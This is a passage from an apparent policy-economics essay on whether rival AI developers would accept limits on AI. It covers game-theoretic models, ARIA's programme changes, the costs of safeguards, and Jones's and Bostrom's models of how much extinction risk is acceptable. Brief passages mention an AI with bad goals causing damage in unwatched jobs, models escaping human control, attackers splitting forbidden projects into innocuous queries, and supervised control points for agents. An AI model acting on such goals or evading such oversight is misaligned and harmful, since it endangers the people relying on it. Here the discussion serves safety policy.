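The most important assumption is the 50% risk of an accident. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident guess and did not estimate it from evidence. If racing had only a 5% chance of ending in an accident, α would have to exceed 96% for the game to be a stag hunt, and a limit that kept 5% of the value would be acceptable to rivals for only about ten months. In the ten-year case, the agreement is stable only if the risk of an accident from racing is above about 34%.

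Each player must also know that the other sees the danger. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that a player who doubts this will expect the rival to race ahead, and will want to get there first. In January 2025 he thought that the heads of the leading AI companies had this common knowledge, but that many other decision-makers did not.

How long rivals would accept a limit also depends on how patient they are. At a discount rate of 1% instead of 5.33%, they would accept the 5% limit for about 74 years. Governments that care about future generations might use a rate that low, but a company that has to raise money next year probably won't.

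### The agreement that didn't come

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition for an £18 million grant to build specialised AI for the gatekeeper, and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and that he now thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to develop.

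Dalrymple's former programme later dropped a planned round of projects in areas such as power grids and supply chains. The projects were meant to show that powerful AI could be sold in a safer form than a general chatbot. But by then, according to the programme's web page, developers had made high-risk AI openly available, which disproved the hypothesis that they might not.

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis. She wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The gatekeeper's technology may still be useful, but the programme no longer depends on rivals agreeing to use it.

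Dalrymple now goes further, saying in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that a general slowdown is no longer viable. One reason is China's project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. If China's leaders have good reason to think the project will succeed, they have less reason to accept a deal. The other reason is that people no longer see the risk as very high. He says some players would now be happier racing than if everyone magically slowed down, which is a deadlock in his own game.

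His estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen from more than 70% in 2022 to less than 5%. Using 5% as the accident risk in the game gives an answer similar to his, though the two risks aren't exactly the same. A 15-year limit that kept 5% of the value would be a deadlock. He bases his optimism largely on his conversations with recent models, and admits he can't pass this evidence on to others. Someone who still thinks the risk is 50% should draw a different conclusion about whether an agreement is desirable, but not about whether other players will accept one.

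One country can pay for resilience without anyone else's consent. Britain announced about £600 million of funding in October 2026, largely for defence against AI threats to health and security, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. But resilience could make agreement harder. If better defences cut the accident risk in the ten-year case from 50% to 30%, racing would be less dangerous for everyone, and breaking an agreement would become more attractive than keeping it.

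Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could agree on measures against misuse, such as offering the most powerful models only to vetted organisations. The public would lose access to the best models, but each country could keep developing AI for its own army and chosen companies, so neither would have to fall behind.

### Common rules and ways to check them

A rule that binds every developer removes the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. If all image generators had been required to refuse the same requests, DALL·E 2's users would have had little reason to leave. Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to use similar standards, so that they don't compete by lowering them.

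Voluntary policies can become common rules. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic's, and that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law won't necessarily require every measure the companies promised, but competitors share the burden of those it does require.

Common rules can also make safety cheaper, because some of the expense comes from the race between developers and would disappear if the race ended. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research in fields such as weapons development, companies will need security strong enough to stop theft by powerful governments. But a company no longer needs to treat a rival as a threat to its models if that rival is subject to a credible safety regime.

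Rules need penalties when players can gain by cheating. For example, a 20-year limit that keeps 5% of AI's value creates a prisoner's dilemma if the accident risk is 50%, Dalrymple's original figure. Limiting together is worth 0.38 to each player and breaking away is worth 0.49, so a penalty of slightly more than 0.11 would remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors caught only half of all cheaters, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

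Sharing the benefits also helps. In the ten-year case, a player needs 57% confidence in the rival partly because losing a race leaves it with only a tenth of the winner's value. If the loser got half the winner's value, 41% would be enough. But this only works if the player trusts the company or government promising to share, and it might be very hard to hold the winner of a race to superintelligence to its word.

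Machine-checked proofs could let rivals verify one another's systems without trusting one another. Dalrymple suggested sending an encrypted proof to five computing centres around the world, which would each check it with different software. Cryptographic methods might also let a company show that a proof is correct without revealing the company's secrets, but adapting them to this purpose needs more work, according to Ammann's thesis.

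But a proof about one system can't show that its owner isn't training another in secret. To rule that out, inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and what they are running, as under Plan A. This inspection is much more intrusive than checking a product, and a government may refuse it even if it would gladly accept the limit.

### Will buyers pay for safety?

Some customers may choose the safer system without a law requiring it. Britain spends about £3 billion a year on balancing its electricity supply and demand, and Dalrymple says that operators are right not to trust ordinary AI with these decisions. Suppose an AI with no guarantees could cut this cost by 15%, and a system with a safety proof could cut it by only 10%. If the operator would never install the first one, the proof saves it £300 million a year rather than costing it 5% of the budget.

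Ammann's thesis cites an American military research programme in which software with formally proven components, including software on a helicopter with a pilot, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. Such proofs have taken too much work to write for large systems, but ARIA hopes that AI will change this. It aims for each application to bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once the technology is mature. None of its projects has yet shown that buyers will pay on this scale.

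The larger difficulty is that buyers pay for the safety they receive themselves. A grid operator will pay to prevent blackouts, but it has much less reason to pay more for a model because its developer guards it against theft or runs expensive tests to make sure the next version won't escape human control. Someone who wants an unusual picture may even prefer an image generator with fewer safeguards. Demand for assurance can therefore fund reliability, but it funds little of the work that reduces risks to everyone else.

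Rivals can share some of those costs by funding research they can all use. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft joined a British-led fund for research on making AI act as people intend. OpenAI's £5.6 million and other contributions brought the fund to more than £27 million, for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

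Shared research lowers what Leike calls the development tax without putting any one company at a disadvantage. But the funding is still small, since £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate CNA uses, or 0.3% of the more than $12 billion that CNA says Anthropic alone had in operating expenses the previous year. Companies that use the research also still have to accept any resulting loss of performance.

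### Saving the expensive safeguards for dangerous tasks

A developer can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of a safeguard by using it only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose that 1% of tasks are dangerous and that a very careful system costs ten times as much to run as an ordinary one. If an ordinary task costs one unit, 100 tasks would cost 99 + 10 = 109 units instead of 100, an increase of 9%. If the careful system cost 100 times as much but only one task in 1,000 needed it, the increase would be 9.9%.

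An average increase of 9% is close to the level Leike thinks might lose a market, but the developer needn't spread it evenly. It could charge more for the dangerous tasks and leave the price of the other 99% unchanged. A bank about to move all its accounts to new software might happily pay $1,000 for careful work instead of $100, since a mistake could cost it millions.

The calculation assumes that every task needs the same amount of computing. If the dangerous 1% of tasks are long jobs that account for a tenth of all computing, using ten times as much computing for them raises the total by 90%.

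It also assumes that the developer can tell which tasks are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 out of a million tasks are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The careful system then handles 9,900 dangerous tasks and 19,800 harmless ones, which raises the total cost by about 27% instead of 9%. The other 100 dangerous tasks go through without the extra protection.

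Developers can make the sorting easier by designing the work so that dangerous actions pass through a few controlled points. Companies already do this with money. Most employees can't make payments from the company's bank account and have to ask someone who can. An AI agent could likewise write and test software freely but have to ask a more carefully supervised system to install it in a power station.

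This works less well if the danger can come from any task. An attacker can split a forbidden project into harmless-looking questions, and an AI with bad goals could do damage during a job that nobody thought needed watching.

Safeguards may also weaken a developer's competitive position much more than one would expect from its computing bill. AI research is among the activities that most need careful supervision, because a model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults. This research also determines which company has the best model next year. A company whose safeguards double the time its research takes could fall far behind, even if those safeguards apply to only 1% of what its AI does.

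## When is the value given up worth the risk avoided?

Even if every rival obeyed a limit, it would not be worth adopting if it prevented too little harm. Deciding whether it is worth adopting means comparing a higher standard of living with a lower chance that everyone dies. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares the two using the value people already place on staying alive. In the United States that is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

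In Jones's simplest model, society switches on a powerful AI, chooses how many years to run it, and then switches it off. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Another year is worth the danger as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. If the AI adds 10% a year at an annual risk of 1%, society should run it until v has risen from 6 to 10.

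How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ in RAND's model. With γ at 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption would have grown 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be 33%. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

In Jones's model, if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Since nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% one, the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

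### Why longer lives change the answer

A richer version of the model lets AI lengthen lives as well. Society chooses once, and the whole danger comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case:

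| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. With γ at 2, a year at today's American living standard is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption only 7, so unlimited wealth can't justify much danger. This limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, so for anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances that extend life.

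These calculations compare AI with an economy that grows by 2% a year and makes no medical progress. In the simpler model, the economy doesn't grow at all. When Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added 2% growth without AI to that model, the best period for running the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in the case where the change mattered most. The same gamble is less attractive when the safe alternative is better, and limited AI would be a much better alternative than ordinary growth.

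### Adding limited AI to the comparison

Suppose that limited AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 1.5 and unrestricted AI would multiply it by 4. Lives stay the same length, limited AI is perfectly safe, and unrestricted AI carries a one-time extinction risk δ. A year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, as in Jones's model, and being dead is worth 0. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year is

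u(c) = 6 + ln c, with logarithmic utility, or

u(c) = 7 − 1/c, with γ at 2.

Unrestricted AI is worth the risk δ if (1 − δ) × u(4) is greater than the value of the alternative. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − u(1)/u(4) when the alternative is no AI, and 1 − u(1.5)/u(4) when it is limited AI.

| | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year without AI | 6 | 6 |
| Value of a year with limited AI | 6.41 | 6.33 |
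| Value of a year with unrestricted AI | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| Highest acceptable risk, compared with no AI | 18.8% | 11.1% |
| Highest acceptable risk, compared with limited AI | 13.3% | 6.2% |

A person with a γ of 2 who puts the danger at 8% should choose unrestricted AI over no AI, but limited AI over both. If they considered only unrestricted AI and no AI, they would take a risk that limited AI makes unnecessary.

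The larger the share of value that limited AI keeps, the less risk is acceptable. In this example, limited AI keeps only a sixth of the extra consumption (0.5 out of 3), but it keeps 29% of the extra well-being with logarithmic utility and 44% with γ at 2, because the first gains in consumption matter most. The highest acceptable risk is lower by exactly those well-being percentages than when the alternative is no AI. If limited AI kept 90% of the extra well-being, the acceptable risk would be 90% lower.

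The multiples of 1.5 and 4 are invented, but some conclusions hold for a wide range of them. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 9.5% when limited AI is available. A large enough increase in consumption would justify almost any risk if utility is logarithmic. If unrestricted AI only doubled consumption, the highest acceptable risk would be 2.6% with γ at 2, or 4.3% with logarithmic utility.

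Limited AI might also be dangerous. If it carried a 2% extinction risk, the acceptable risk from unrestricted AI would rise from 6.2% to 8.0% with γ at 2. The choice in the example is also permanent. If people could start with limited AI and switch to unrestricted AI once it became less dangerous, the limited option would be worth more and the acceptable risk would be lower.

The highest acceptable risk depends most on the assumption that lives stay the same length. Suppose unrestricted AI would also double the years people have left, and each year counts equally. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 53% if limited AI adds no years, 30% if it delivers half of the extra years, and 6.2% if it delivers all of them. So the share of future medical progress that limited AI can deliver matters far more than the share of GDP. It is also harder to estimate, since even AlphaFold has yet to produce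 a visible increase in early drug research.

### What is a lower risk worth in money?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks what society should pay for safety if AI development goes ahead. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person ($85,000).

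By the same calculation, a limit on AI can be worth a large loss of output. RAND's break-even amounts for keeping AI as a tool are 1.2 to 2.8 years of output, or about $100,000–240,000 per person. A limit that cut extinction risk by 1 to 2.4 percentage points would justify that loss, although RAND's figures leave out any years of life that AI agents might add.

Spending on safety research can reduce risk while society keeps the benefits of AI. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across ten million runs with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the runs it is zero.

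These percentages look much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.6 years of GDP, but Jones values removing all of the removable risk at only 0.6 years. The mistake seems to come from measuring the cost in decades of income and the value of life in single years of consumption. When both are measured in the same unit, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the extinction risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, which Jones cites as one of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers, society should spend about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's larger point therefore still holds for people who think the risk is as high as those researchers do.

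### Learning before committing

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody works on safety in the meantime, because people may find out how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be seriously harmful, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that students learn less.

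In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. In this example, the least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first, and the whole economy should adopt it only after about 40 years.

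A better technology can justify slower adoption because its misuse does more damage, and that damage grows along with the technology. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The size of this effect depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. At that rate, permanent damage that grows at 3.8% a year is as bad as 500 years of damage at its present level, compared with 71 years if it grows at 2.6%. The result also reverses if the harm is smaller than the output the technology produces, and faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner.

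Private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This supports limits on particular uses more than a ceiling on all AI. Legal uncertainty can also discourage more innovation than intended. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

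Acemoglu and Lensman's model has two limitations that matter for AI. First, society in the model learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, so caution never slows learning. That may be reasonable for AI-written disinformation, which is easy to study on a small scale, but it is doubtful for superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something and that a few experiments could then be worthwhile. Second, the model doesn't include deaths that occur while people wait for the technology.

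If economic gains come slowly, waiting gives up the least value at the start. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's reasons for expecting little extra growth over the next decade or two. But harm could come sooner. Jones points out that the weak links that delay the benefits also make harm easier, because a hacker with a powerful AI has to break only one, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory.

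### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now.

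The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The number depends on the spectacular medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

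Few people want to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. In his basic version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. If it removes only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

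Limited AI changes this calculation if it saves lives in the meantime. Suppose it halved the death rate to 1/80. With safety improving by 10% a year, people should then wait until the risk is 10%:

| Risk at the start | Best wait at today's death rate | Best wait if limited AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 15.3 years |

The table exaggerates the effect because it halves the death rate at once, whereas Bostrom expects clinical trials and slow distribution to delay any cures from AI short of superintelligence. In his more detailed models, which also discount the future by 3% a year, even cutting the death rate to 1/1,400 lengthens the best wait only moderately. But he agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best date back considerably. If people knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer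 to wait 50 years.

The more detailed models also make different assumptions about when safety improves. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can test the real system and use it in their research, so he would move quickly until then and pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly from the start makes more sense if people can learn about the danger beforehand. Much of the disagreement about when to slow down is about what researchers can learn from weaker systems.

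In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people have more to gain from speed than younger people, but Häggström, who is 58, thinks the race towards superintelligence makes him less likely to reach 65. He and Bostrom disagree about the facts at least as much as about ethics, since someone who thinks launching superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should want to wait at any age.

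A LessWrong commenter objected that the calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem, and that people will still quote it as a reason to speed up AI development. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral standpoint, all things considered, but that it might deserve a vote in a "moral parliament" of several views. In the preface to a forum version of the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

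### Can people recover what they postpone?

Aguirre's Keep The Future Human weighs the losses from delaying superintelligence against an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting". If people postpone superintelligence, they can still have it later, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. This holds for humanity as a whole, but some people would not live long enough to benefit. At present death rates, between 7% and 8% of the world's population would die during a ten-year delay, and those whom superintelligence would have saved would lose as much as if a catastrophe had killed them.

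The asymmetry is much stronger for future generations. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose 0.001% of that time. Reducing the extinction risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would make up for that loss. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count equally, even very long delays could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely.

People alive today may also care about more than their own survival. Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. Jones notes that many people don't see these as equally bad. One reason, given in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that someone who cares about their children can partly make up for their own death by leaving descendants, but extinction leaves no descendants.

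In Jones's calculations, giving more weight to the future can justify either more risk or less. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves, since every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. The rise to 91% holds only because the choice is now or never. If people could get the same medical benefits 20 years later at less risk, nearly all of those later generations would have them anyway.

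Delaying superintelligence can be dangerous because it leaves people exposed for longer to other threats it might protect them from, such as engineered diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is large compared with the risk from those other threats. If the other threats came to 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than about 1 percentage point to reduce the total risk.

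The asymmetry also depends on the wait ending. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, especially if an international body enforced it everywhere. Each generation of healthy, comfortable leaders might have reasons to put off the launch, and the benefits could be lost for good. A permanent ban would still be less bad than extinction. In the three-way example with γ at 2, people lose 6% of the well-being they could have had under a permanent limit and all of it under extinction.

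Governments can act to prevent catastrophes without first deciding how much future people count. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention because of the present citizens' lives at stake. They think a policy based mainly on future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which a democratic government couldn't impose.

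### Who bears the losses?

People differ widely in how much they would gain from an early launch, which an average doesn't show. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to benefit most, because they may not survive a delay and have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Healthy young people can wait longer for better odds. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore accept a shorter delay.

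Jones's model gives a similar result for income. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. If AI raised everyone's consumption by 10% a year, the poorer person should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4% and the richer one only 0.8%.

But the poorer person's willingness to accept risk depends on getting the 10%. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI and the poor got only 2% a year, the poorer person should accept no more than a 0.8% risk either. Everyone would still face the danger, including people in countries that had no say in the decision. Jones (2025) points out in slides that a much richer society would have an enormous amount to redistribute, though the transition might be hard. These models don't address whether the rich would share it, which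 is a political question.

Aguirre expects a ban on AGI to save many jobs, but thinks the remaining AI would still displace a great many people over a period of years. He suggests some form of basic income, along with public funds that own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens.

### What GDP leaves out

By Jones's figures, a treatment that gives an American one more healthy year is worth $250,000, even if it adds only its $1,000 price to GDP. A limit on AI that delayed such treatments could therefore do great harm while hardly affecting GDP. If the limit delayed only better advertising, it could reduce GDP but harm almost nobody.

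Work has value beyond the pay. Jones thinks it is good that people work less as they get richer, but adds that some work is meaningful and that people may choose to keep paying for human art, music and sport. If an agent replaces a teacher who loved the job, GDP includes the saving but not the teacher's loss. An AI tool that helps the teacher plan lessons might add less to output but leave both teacher and pupils better off. But many jobs are dull or dangerous, and a rule that preserved them would also have a downside.

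People may also want to make certain decisions themselves, even if a machine would decide slightly better. Aguirre mentions court cases and decisions about life and death, where handing the choice to a machine could violate legal or moral principles. A court that kept its human judges would decide fewer cases, but the public might reasonably prefer that to verdicts nobody could question.

The largest omission may be the distribution of power, because two limits could cost the same GDP and leave very different people in charge. Aguirre fears that AGI would concentrate power in a few companies, in governments or in the AI itself, and he sees a ban as the most important protection. But limits can also concentrate power. If developers release their best models only to approved customers, those customers gain an advantage over everyone else. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national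 security could push AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.
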